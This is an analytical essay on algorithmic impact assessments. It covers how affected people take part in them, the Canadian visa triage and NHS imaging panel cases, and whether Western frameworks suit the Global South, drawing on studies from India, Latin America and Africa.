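For *Putting AI ethics to work* (2021), Ayling and Chapman collected 169 documents published between 2016 and 2020 and kept the 39 that offered a practical AI ethics tool, 16 of which they classed as impact assessments. For each tool, they recorded who would apply it and who would use the results.

One list of possible participants is adapted from the EU expert group's work on trustworthy AI and adds users and customers, whom the original list left out. It also adds a "voiceless" category for the environment and for people with little say in society, such as refugees, prisoners and workers who label data for AI systems.

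Developers, product managers and quality assurance staff applied most of the tools, and senior managers used the results. Ayling and Chapman counted only two of the 39 tools as giving a role to users and three as giving one to the voiceless groups. All 16 impact assessments included a checklist or questionnaire, but only five included a process for public participation. Participation is usually a legal requirement in environmental assessment, although according to the review nobody has clearly defined it even there.

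These findings are dated, since the search ended in December 2020, before the EU proposed its AI Act. A small team coded the documents, which show only how the tools were supposed to work. A company might have consulted its users even if its tool didn't recommend it, or skipped a consultation that the tool did recommend. But the 2025 review by Kuehnert and colleagues also found few tools for the people a system affects, so the gap has probably not closed.

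### Asking people to write stories

Kieslich and colleagues propose a method called scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning, in which people with different backgrounds write short stories about a technology's future effects. It works roughly like this:

1. The organisers decide whom to invite. They include people who build the technology, people who use it and people from marginalised groups.
2. They explain what the technology can and can't do, and what makes a good story.
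3. Each participant writes a story with a setting, characters and a plot that leads to some impact.
4. The participants explain which values are at stake, or who should prevent the harm and how.
5. The researchers label the impacts in each story and group them into themes. They can count the themes, but they keep quotations so that readers can see what the writers meant.

One advantage of a story is that the writer has to work out how the harm would happen. For "discrimination", the writer might describe a courier whose benefit stops in the same week she loses half her shifts.

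*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) tried this on the news industry. The researchers recruited 156 EU residents, in equal numbers as news consumers, content creators such as journalists, and technology developers. Each wrote a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news in five years' time. The researchers removed stories that were off topic or that AI had probably written, which left 119.

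News consumers, content creators and developers all described job losses, errors, bias and trouble telling fact from fiction. Only news consumers raised mental harm, only content creators raised the blurring of journalism and advertising, and only developers raised freedom of expression. This supports the claim that the impacts identified depend on whom you ask. But the comparison shows only whether a group mentioned an impact, not how often, so some of the differences may come from a single story. Oddly, copyright is listed only for news consumers, though professional writers have more reason to worry about it.

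The organisers' choices also affected the results. Before writing, participants read that generative AI has problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, so it isn't surprising that every group wrote about errors and bias. Kieslich and colleagues accept that instructions can skew the stories.

For *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), 106 people in the US wrote about personal chatbots and could choose whether to describe good or bad effects:

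| | Desirable impacts | Undesirable impacts |
|---|---|---|
| On individuals | 47 stories (44%) | 40 stories (38%) |
| On society | 5 stories (5%) | 26 stories (25%) |

The writers imagined chatbots that helped people lose weight, find confidence or finish their work sooner. When they wrote about society, they mostly described harms, such as unemployment and misinformation. An assessor who considered only effects on users would therefore get a much more favourable picture than one who also considered society.

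Some concerns came up only once. One writer expected birth rates to fall as people became isolated, and another expected chatbots to contribute to the abandonment of religion. Such ideas are easy to overlook when concerns are ranked by how often they appear, and the researchers have to judge whether a rare idea is an insight or a fantasy. White participants described undesirable impacts more often than others did (59% compared with 44%), but the researchers call this result exploratory because the sample was small.

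Both studies recruited people through an online survey company, so neither sample represents the public. In the news study, 84 of the 119 writers had a university degree. The stories also don't show which values should take priority. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) extends the method to proposals for who should address the harms and how, but somebody still has to choose between them.

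Language models could make the method cheaper by reducing the need for writers. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of such methods, describes a project in which a model wrote many scenarios about a policy under the EU AI Act. The researchers later showed scenarios to members of the public, who suggested policies of their own. But when a model writes the scenarios, it also makes the first selection of impacts, so people may never discuss a harm that it left out.

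### The visa triage case

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary resident visa applications from overseas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official assessment of this software with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The software sorts applications by complexity and can automatically approve the eligibility part of some of them. Only officers can refuse an application, and they also check whether each applicant is admissible to Canada. They don't see the software's rules or its analysis of the case. The model is a decision tree, a chain of simple tests that a person can follow. Canada's National Research Council reviewed it and suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

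The official assessment rated the system Level II (moderate) and its effect on people's rights "little to no impact". The department's reasons were that the software only sorts applications, automates only positive decisions and follows immigration law. It had little room to say more, since only nine of the form's 65 risk questions have space for a long answer. The department reported tests for bias and other checks, but many of the documents behind them aren't public. It consulted academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers. Das and colleagues don't mention any consultation with applicants.

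To study the applicants' side, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, dated June 2021 to September 2025. A program sorted the posts into 42 clusters by meaning, and the researchers checked the clusters by hand. Three clusters were specifically about this visa and covered reasons for refusal, waiting times, and when and how to apply. The researchers read these posts closely, labelled what people were trying to find out, and compared this with the official documents. They found three mismatches, which they call asymmetries.

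The *epistemic asymmetry* is unequal access to the reasons for a decision. One person wrote about a friend who reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour stopover in Canada. An officer refused the visa, partly for insufficient finances. The writer asked, "Is this not enough?" A peer reviewer could follow the department's model, but applicants had to guess the criteria by comparing their cases.

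*Jurisdictional asymmetry* means that people subject to the same rules are in different positions depending on their nationality and where they apply. An Afghan living in Kuwait wondered whether to apply alone or with family, and how much money to show. The official assessment mentions bias testing by gender but contains little about nationality or wealth.

The *temporal-relational asymmetry* concerns how waiting affects people's lives and relationships. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for a birth in November, but officers had already refused them visas. The department regards a refusal as reversible. The decision can be reversed, but parents who get their visas in January would still have missed the birth.

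Das and colleagues add that the software's benefits are uneven. It speeds up routine applications, while complicated ones continue to face long waits.

The evidence has serious limits. The three clusters contain about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. Deleted posts are missing, and people with a problem are probably more likely to post than people whose visas arrived on time. Das and colleagues don't treat the posts as representative.

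Applicants also can't tell what the algorithm did. They see a refusal or a delay, but an officer decided to refuse them, and the delay might have been longer without the software. So the department could be right that the software has little effect on rights, even if the visa system as a whole treats people harshly.

The posts are better evidence of what the department should measure. It could compare waiting times before and after it introduced the software, separately for each nationality and for simple and complicated cases. An assessment team that had talked to applicants would have had good reason to make this comparison.

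### From notice to a shared decision

There are several ways to involve people in an assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2022), in *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare*, distinguishes informing people and consulting them from letting them collaborate on a system's design. For the fraud score, the options might look like this:

| Form | What claimants can do | What the agency can still do alone |
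|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn that software scores their claims | Everything |
| Consultation | Answer a survey or comment on a plan | Ignore the answers |
| Deliberation | Question the developers and propose changes | Reject the proposals |
| Co-design | Help choose the data and the safeguards | Decide whether to launch |
| Shared decision | Approve or block the launch | Nothing that requires their consent |

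More participation isn't always better. Few people would want to help design software that books meeting rooms, and a notice is probably enough for that. But organisations can also call a survey "participation" when they don't intend to change anything. *Scenarios in Computing Research* found that the most common reason for using scenarios was to gather people's needs and values, and that this coincided with consultation, the least involved form of participation. Canada's AIA gives departments points for consultation but doesn't make it a condition of launching a system.

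### A patient panel for NHS scans

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, designed a deliberative process for a proposed National Medical Imaging Platform. England's National Health Service (NHS) would collect X-rays and other scans on the platform, and companies and researchers would apply to use them for AI. *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development* traces the idea to a database of chest scans from the COVID-19 pandemic. The platform didn't exist when the Institute published its design, so nobody had tried the process, which has seven steps:

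1. The applicant team spends three to five hours describing the best and worst cases, who might suffer and what it could do about it.
2. An NHS data access committee screens out incomplete or careless applications.
3. A panel of patients and other members of the public questions the team and discusses its answers.
4. The team revises its assessment.
5. The committee decides whether the team can use the scans.
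6. The NHS publishes the assessment.
7. The team updates it as the project changes.

The panel would have 25 to 30 paid members from groups that usually have little say, and 8 to 12 of them would attend each workshop. Two independent experts, called "critical friends", would help them examine the proposal. An NHS rapporteur would write an account of the discussion, and the panellists would check it.

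The committee would receive this account along with the team's revised assessment. If the two differed significantly, it could ask the team to do more work or refuse access, so the team couldn't quietly drop an awkward objection. The committee also controls the access the team needs, which gives its questions more force than a public comment period would.

In an earlier version, applicants would have run their own workshops. But small companies told the Institute that they struggled to recruit patients, and the Institute worried about "participation washing", in which a team plays down what participants said. It therefore proposed that the NHS AI Lab run every workshop. This solves only part of the problem, because the Institute says the organiser should be independent of both the applicants and the NHS, while the Lab is part of the NHS and its job is to speed up the adoption of AI.

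### Pay, selection and power

Participating in an impact assessment is work. Telling strangers how a late payment led to an eviction may take a claimant more effort than filling in a survey, and the people assessors most want to hear from could be invited most often. The Institute would pay every panellist but concedes that the money may not reflect the labour involved.

Organisations can object that this makes participation too expensive. Kieslich and colleagues answer that protecting people doesn't have to be cheap. That is fair for a system that decides who gets benefits, but holding a workshop for every minor tool would be wasteful. However, somebody has to decide which tools are minor before hearing from the people who might disagree. For this reason, the Institute wanted every application that passed the first screening to go to a workshop, at least until the committee had enough past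 cases to learn from.

Choosing panel members is harder to get right than paying them. In the fraud score example, a tenth of claimants have irregular work. If the agency picked ten claimants at random, there would be about a one in three chance that none had irregular work, so the panel could easily miss the system's worst effect. The agency can avoid this by deliberately inviting people from that group, as the Institute's design does for underrepresented patients. But some people won't be able or willing to come. The chatbot study cites surveys in which people on low incomes and people from ethnic minorities were among the least likely to engage with AI at all.

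How closely a panel needs to mirror the population depends on what the panel is for. An unrepresentative panel can still find impacts that the experts overlooked, because one person who has lived through a harm can be enough to add it to the list. Representation matters more when the panel decides how many delayed payments are acceptable for each fraud caught. Ten claimants can't speak for all claimants, let alone for taxpayers, and a majority of them might accept a burden that falls on somebody else.

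The most serious objection is that people can take part without having power. The Institute admits that a workshop is not guaranteed to change a system's design. Ideally, participants would have direct power over design decisions and be invited back before launch to say whether the system should go ahead.

Giving the panel a full veto is questionable because officials answer to the law and eventually to voters, while a panel may answer to nobody. A reasonable compromise would require the agency to reply publicly to each objection and let an outside body that can stop the launch judge the replies. The panel would then have influence without having to settle the conflict between claimants and taxpayers alone.

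### When nobody knows what the system is for

Unlike the fraud score, a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed task, so its provider can't easily list the people it will affect or the values at stake. In the 106 chatbot stories, characters used the same kind of product to plan a diet, find company, screen job applicants, write novels and cheat at school.

The legal standard of "reasonably foreseeable" risk also depends on who is trying to foresee it. A company that has never spoken to lonely or depressed users may honestly fail to predict that they will treat its chatbot as a therapist. Kieslich and colleagues object that the standard leaves out risks nobody has identified yet. But it would be unfair to punish a company for something nobody could have predicted. One solution is to count a risk as foreseeable if the company would have found it by making a serious effort, including talking to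 a range of users.

Stories can add to the list of risks, but they provide little evidence of how likely each one is. Kieslich and colleagues aimed for plausible futures rather than predictions, and they paid a bonus for the best tenth of the stories, with creativity as one of the criteria. The news stories from 2023 are set in 2028, so it is too early to know how many of their events will happen.

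Another approach is to assess each use separately. The benefits agency can assess a chatbot that answers claimants' questions, even if the provider can't assess everything else the chatbot might do. This works as long as the use stays the same. But staff might start asking the chatbot to summarise claims, and later to suggest which ones look suspicious. The agency would then have a fraud score that nobody had decided to introduce or assess. To prevent this, it would have to assess each new use and check how staff use the software.

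AI agents, which take a series of actions with little supervision, make this harder because their steps can vary even when the task is fixed. An agent told to reduce a backlog of claims might write to claimants, request documents or close files. Assessors could start from the agent's permissions and consider the worst it could do with them. An agent that can read claims but can't change them or contact anyone is unlikely to delay a payment by itself, though an official might still delay one on its advice.

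Assessors who look at an agent's permissions don't have to predict every use, but they will often overstate the danger, because most agents will never do the worst thing their permissions allow. They can also miss gradual effects, such as claimants who give up asking for help because they can never reach a person. To find those effects, the agency would have to talk to claimants again after the launch, including people who have stopped claiming.

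## Do the frameworks suit places other than those where they were written?

Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical fraud score sells it to a benefits agency in a second country, where relatives often share one phone. The software treats several claims from the same number as a sign of fraud, a rule that worked well enough where the vendor trained it. The new agency copies a foreign assessment form and truthfully answers that the software passed its accuracy tests, that claimants can complain, and that it is legal to use. But the tests used the first country's records, the complaints page is in English, and the second country has no law on automated decisions.

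Most of the best-known frameworks come from Europe and North America. Critics argue that these frameworks depend on institutions and habits that are less common in the Global South, a contested term for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and much of Asia.

### What the frameworks take for granted

The EU's fundamental rights assessment goes to a regulator, which can ask questions, but this helps little where nobody can make an agency disclose its files. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), a paper from the auditing organisation Eticas, describes Amnesty International's attempt to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records. Amnesty couldn't get access to the system, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

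Frameworks also assume that people can get a bad decision corrected. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021), a researcher interviewed for the study said that when a central server makes the decisions, communities don't know why their welfare has stopped or whom to ask. Local officials used to help with such problems, but AI systems had removed them from the process. Courts do sometimes intervene. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups challenged a facial recognition system meant for finding fugitives. Experts appointed through the case found in 2022 that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and a court ruled the system unconstitutional.

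Representative data is hard to get where many people are offline. At the time of the study, about half of India's population had no internet access, and women, rural people and Adivasis (India's Indigenous peoples) were the most likely to lack it. Collecting more records doesn't always help, because a record may not describe the person named on it. Women often borrow phones, and in door-to-door surveys the male head of a household often answers for the women, so his answers are recorded as theirs.

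A duty to inform people assumes that they can read the notice. Many AI systems in India work in English, which only about 10% of Indians understand.

Most forms are designed to identify harm to individuals, but some systems don't assess individuals. Several Indian safety apps let users mark places as unsafe and turn the marks into a score for each area, which the police can use. Sambasivan's interviewees worried that the mostly middle-class users were marking Muslim areas, slums and the neighbourhoods of Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest. This could lead to heavier policing of everyone who lives there, although no resident has a score to contest.

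Finally, frameworks tend to assume that the developer can be held to account locally. A Latin American government built a child-welfare model, discussed below, with an academic centre on another continent. In such cases the developer, the company that hosts the software and the agency that uses it may be in different countries, and each can say that another is accountable.

Europe and North America also meet these conditions only partly, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge. For example, the people affected by mistakes in Canada's visa software live abroad and have little influence over Canadian officials. The places differ only in degree, but a form that still works when one condition is missing may be useless when four are.

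### Fairness in India

Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers with long experience of marginalised communities or social justice. They also studied news reports and policy documents about AI in India. They argue that research on algorithmic fairness takes its categories from the West, particularly the US. Fairness researchers mostly test for bias by race and gender, and they name their measures after ideas in US law, such as equal opportunity.

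In India a test would also have to cover caste and religion, and adding two categories to a form would not be enough. A surname often reveals both, but there is no large public dataset of Indian names to test with. Postcodes are a weaker clue than in the US, because slums and expensive houses often have the same postcode. Even within India, the same fact can mean opposite things. One interviewee said that owning a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but makes you the richest person in a village.

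Some popular lending apps judged borrowers by whether they phoned their parents every day or had more than 58 contacts. Some women expected the scoring to count against them and borrowed in the names of male relatives. The women repaid the loans, but the men presumably got the good credit history. An assessor who checked an app's records for bias against women would therefore start from data that the bias had already distorted.

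Sambasivan and colleagues also point to a different idea of fairness. India's constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas for groups such as Dalits and Adivasis. If a college with 100 places reserves 30 for these groups, and they would get only 10 in a ranking by exam score, then software that follows the quota admits 20 people with lower scores than 20 others it rejects. The software is biased if fairness means treating people with equal scores equally, but if fairness means repairing centuries of exclusion, it would be biased without the quota. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's method of starting from what fairness is for could handle this conflict, but only if the people applying it know why India has quotas.

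The more radical claim is that fixing the model may be "window dressing" when its makers are far removed from the people it affects. Police in eight Indian states used a facial recognition service built by retraining a Western model on photos of Indian film stars. An assessment could truthfully report that the developers had adapted the model to Indian faces, even though film stars are mostly light-skinned and people the software misidentified would still have needed a way to complain.

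The researchers chose the interviewees for their expertise, not as a sample of the people these systems affect, and thirty-six interviews can't show how often each problem occurs. They do show that specific assumptions have failed in specific systems, which is reason enough to doubt a form copied from another place.

### Who sets the terms?

Some critics think the mismatch has historical causes. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) uses "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. On this view, a few governments and companies set the rules for AI, while other places supply data, cheap labour and test sites. Mohamed and colleagues want developers to question the politics of a system throughout their work, which they contrast with impact assessments done as "secondary tasks". An assessor who took this seriously would ask why a company is testing its product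 in this country first, and who will keep the data when the trial ends.

Those are good questions, but some of the examples can be explained without the theory. One is Palantir's policing software in New Orleans, which is in the US. A simpler explanation is that companies experiment where the people affected have little power to object, and this fits both New Orleans and a former colony. Colonial history may still explain why people in a given place have so little power. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against reducing everything to "the West and the rest".

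International bodies have mostly responded by inviting more people to take part. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, describes a "paradox of participation", in which an organisation includes people from the Global South without shifting control of the money, the agenda or the final decisions. Patient panels have a similar problem, since they can advise on a system without having any power over it. Png wants people from the Global South to have a recognised role in challenging how decisions are made, defining harms and proposing other ways to govern AI.

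Civil society groups still make this complaint. In March 2026 the digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative asked for resources and a part in setting priorities, according to CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue*. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* calls civil society's participation in formal AI governance, including the international AI summits, "largely symbolic". These groups want a bigger role for themselves, so their statements are better evidence that people feel excluded than of how much influence they have.

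### What AI researchers count as an impact

If researchers in different regions worry about different things, it matters where a form's authors work. *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI* (Brown, Larasati and colleagues, AIES 2024) reviews qualitative studies of how AI researchers and developers think about impact. It separates concerns about the tool, such as poor data or results nobody can explain, from concerns about its wider effects, such as unfairness and social change.

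They found that practitioners nearly everywhere concentrate on legality, bias and data quality. In one Australian study, 21 practitioners cared more about complying with the law than about broader ethical effects. But practitioners in low- and middle-income countries seemed more aware of how wealth and political power shape what AI does. In a study of Senegal and Cambodia, foreign consultants and governments were key actors, and people in Senegal said that private companies held much of the data they needed. A Senegalese researcher might therefore want to know who owns the data before considering its quality, which a typical assessment form asks about.

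The evidence for a regional difference is thin. Brown and colleagues found 27 suitable papers. Eleven covered North America, Europe, Australia and Taiwan, two covered the Asia-Pacific region, two had participants from several regions, and 12 didn't describe who took part. A further search for underrepresented countries added only four works. The review included only papers in English and excluded studies of a single field, such as health, where researchers in poorer countries may do much of their work.

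Brown and colleagues mistakenly describe the 36 people in the Indian study as AI researchers. Only 11 of them came from computer science, while nine were activists and six worked in law and public policy. Activists probably talk more about power than engineers do in any country, so some of the apparent difference between regions may be a difference between professions.

### An audit that found poverty

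In a paper published in July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard examine how often anyone checks systems already in use. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The two figures cover different areas, so their ratio would be misleading, and nobody knows how many of the 234 algorithms are still running.

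The count also depends on whether each assessed system is counted separately. A university laboratory in Chile has assessed more than a dozen systems and Eticas another thirteen, so counting them all would take the total above twenty. Even so, the paper found no fully published audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

Much of the paper describes Eticas's own work, including its audit of a child-welfare model in 2019 and 2020. A Latin American government used the model to score 3.9 million children from 280 pieces of information, and sent local offices a monthly list of those at highest risk. Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family. The developers had tested five possible targets and chosen this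 one because the model could predict it best.

On a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.94. But only about 3 in 1,000 children were separated from their families, and at the threshold for alerts the model found 73% of them. If the alerts went to the 5% of children with the highest scores, as the paper indicates, the results for 100,000 children would look roughly like this:

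| | Separated from family | Not separated |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 |

About 4% of the alerts would concern children who were separated, and the model would miss 81 other separated children. An alert may still be useful if it leads to help for a struggling family, but an official who had heard only the figure "0.94" would probably expect very different results.

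Risk scores were higher for children whose parents had less education and who lived in poorer municipalities, so the auditors concluded that in practice the model detected poverty. That pattern alone doesn't prove their point, because poverty can increase real dangers to children. The choice of target is stronger evidence, because the model, like the software in Allegheny County, predicted how others would respond to a family rather than whether the child would be harmed. Children with a relative who had been involved with the agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction.

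The model gave high scores to children with national citizenship 1.62 times as often as to foreign children. The auditors suspected that it assessed migrant children poorly because many have no national identity number. An assessor who didn't know this might have taken the low scores for good news. Indigenous children got higher scores than others, although the developers had deliberately left Indigenous status out of the model. Leaving it out made the difference harder to monitor.

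Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The paper doesn't name the country, so outsiders can't check the findings or learn whether anyone fixed the model. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas's 2021 audit of Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the software's warnings were correct for 68% of the men and 39% of the women, and hospitals can now take that into account.

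The thirteen assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, done between 2022 and 2026 with the German development agency GIZ, were lighter, and Eticas doesn't call them audits. They covered systems such as a landslide warning model in Rwanda, a chatbot for government services in Kenya and a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda. For the coffee tool, the assessors recommended representing women better in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any public release. Such changes are easy to make early in a system's development. Eticas reports that it found risks worth acting on in all thirteen systems. But teams that followed the advice gained no certificate, contract or extra funding, and the paper doesn't report how many followed it.

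### Money or control?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard believe the root cause of the gap is funding. People learn to audit when somebody pays for audits, and in most of the Global South nobody is required to. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than half of one percent for oversight. The paper asks development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. Eticas sells such evaluations and would benefit, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to reject it.

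The child-welfare audit is a problem for a simple version of the argument, because a funder paid for it and the public still learned nothing for six years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also conclude that funding is not enough. They want contracts to guarantee publication before anyone knows what the audit will find.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues think that more money on the same terms would leave the main problem in place (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, November 2026). They studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI models or the methods for testing them. For each project, they asked who decided what to test and how, and who controlled the computers, funding and access to models that the tests needed.

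In four projects, outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design. In five, Africans led the design but depended on resources they didn't control, or never ran a model. In the other three, Africans led the design and controlled at least part of the resources. Only two projects, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African one on detecting sentiment in text, reached what the researchers call high independence.

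A country can contribute to an AI assessment without controlling it, as Kenya's AI Safety Institute did in a 2025 international test of AI agents. Its staff wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, which brought local risks into the test. But Singapore and the UK led it, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice the errors had little control over the scoring.

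Adan and colleagues caution that the link between independence and control of resources is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to repeat a test as part of independence. Kenya may also have chosen its role. Canada, a rich country, had a similar role, which suggests that the division of work in these exercises matters as well as national wealth. Testing models, as these projects did, supplies evidence for an impact assessment but doesn't replace one.

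The two papers disagree less than they first seem to. A foundation grant made the Ugandan team independent by paying for about 20 hours of computing on powerful chips, which no provider could withdraw. In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. The hospitals didn't lead it themselves because they lacked the expertise, institutional support and authority. The cost of hardware wasn't the obstacle, since the analysis ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Money can buy expertise, support and authority in time, but only if the funder lets local people decide what to examine and publish the result.

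### The case for a common standard

One reply to the critics is that human rights aren't only Western, because people elsewhere claim them too. When Kenya's government introduced a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took it to court, relying on the rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination in Kenya's own constitution. Png, who criticises universal definitions of harm, describes this case and cites research on how countries in the South helped write global norms.

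A common standard can also protect people from their own government. The government often does the "local adaptation" itself, so the result may not be democratic. After Delhi police used facial recognition in arresting more than a thousand protesters in 2020, officials defended the software by saying it "does not see faith". An official who believed that might well leave religion out of a local form. An outside standard that required a check for religious bias would then be useful to the minority concerned.

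Countries that agree on a right can still differ on what threatens it. A new identity card reminds some South Africans of the register that the apartheid government used to segregate them by race. A Danish assessor would probably not think of this association, even though privacy is a right in Denmark too. Png mentions a proposal for standards that are "comparable rather than universal", so that countries could define harms for their own circumstances and others could still compare the results.

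Another argument for a common standard is that companies otherwise go where the rules are weakest, which Mohamed and colleagues call "ethics dumping". Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, which tested its tools in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in the UK. A duty that applied to the company's work abroad would have removed that advantage.

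This is a strong argument for having a minimum, but it doesn't show that Europe or North America should write it alone. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a G20 declaration on data flows because they felt it ignored their priorities. Northern rules can also be poor models. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of hiring software, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered did so.

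Countries should probably share a common procedure but each decide much of the content. Publication, a way to complain and an independent check are useful in both India and Canada. People who know the place, including minorities whom a government might prefer to leave out, should decide which groups to compare, what counts as a household and whether a quota is fair.

### UNESCO's attempt at a global tool

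UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) comes closest to this division. It is based on a recommendation that the organisation's 193 member states adopted in 2021, so it has a better claim to represent global views than a Canadian or European form. In an early flyer, UNESCO promised that such assessments would have "universal relevance", but it describes the published tool as "not a universal tool" and tells users to adapt it to their circumstances and their country's rules.

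It begins with questions about whether AI is a proportionate way to reach the goal, whether the system involves social scoring or mass surveillance (which the recommendation rules out), who is responsible, and how the people affected will take part. The team then works through subjects such as fairness, privacy, sustainability, human oversight and public awareness, recording the safeguards and the possible good and bad effects for each.

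The main users are officials who buy AI systems. This suits countries that import most of their software, because a buyer can put the questions to every bidder and use the answers to choose between them. In the example at the start of this section, the second agency could have asked the vendor whether the software had ever dealt with shared phones, and written the answer into the contract. After signing, it would have had much less influence over the vendor. A small country may have little influence even before signing, if only one or two foreign companies offer what it needs.

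UNESCO leaves most of the adaptation to the buyer. An official who doesn't know that caste matters, or would rather not mention it, can leave it out and still complete the form. UNESCO encourages publication but doesn't require it, which is how the child-welfare report disappeared.

There is some evidence that the frameworks have been used elsewhere. According to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, UNESCO worked with GobLab, the Chilean university laboratory mentioned above, to test the method with public and private institutions across Latin America. Eticas also based the guide for its thirteen assessments on UNESCO's recommendation and developed it with partners in Africa and Asia. So organisations outside Europe and North America can carry out assessments of this kind. It is harder to tell whether the assessments lead them to change or reject systems, because that requires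 someone to follow up after a pilot.

### Local alternatives

GobLab has the longest local record. Since 2021 it has worked with Chilean public bodies to check more than a dozen models already in use for bias and transparency. It publishes summaries of the cases, which is more than most governments do, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis from a summary. Because the work is collaborative, an agency that wants to hide problems can presumably decline to take part. Derechos Digitales' *AI in Public Sector*, from a civil society and academic network linked to UNESCO, offers public bodies a transparency template that could help with disclosure, but it doesn't assess impacts.

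India's older practice of social audits could be adapted. In a social audit, villagers meet to check official records against what they know, originally to catch officials who were stealing public money. Sambasivan's interviewees thought that social audits had improved accountability. To audit a fraud score, an agency could show villagers the list of payments it had stopped and ask whether the reasons were true. Nobody would need a phone, English or a lawyer to take part, and villagers would notice at once if the software had flagged a family as a fraud ring because they shared one phone. But a social audit comes after the harm, and a public hearing about who claims benefits could humiliate the people it is meant to help.

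Indigenous data sovereignty, a movement that Png discusses, holds that Indigenous peoples have the right to control data from and about their communities and lands, as groups as well as individuals. Someone would still have to turn this principle into an assessment procedure. It could matter in a case like New Zealand's, where the government's predictive models for child welfare initially targeted Māori, according to Mohamed and colleagues. An ordinary assessment would estimate the effect on each child, while one based on data sovereignty would first require the government to get Māori consent to use their records for this purpose.
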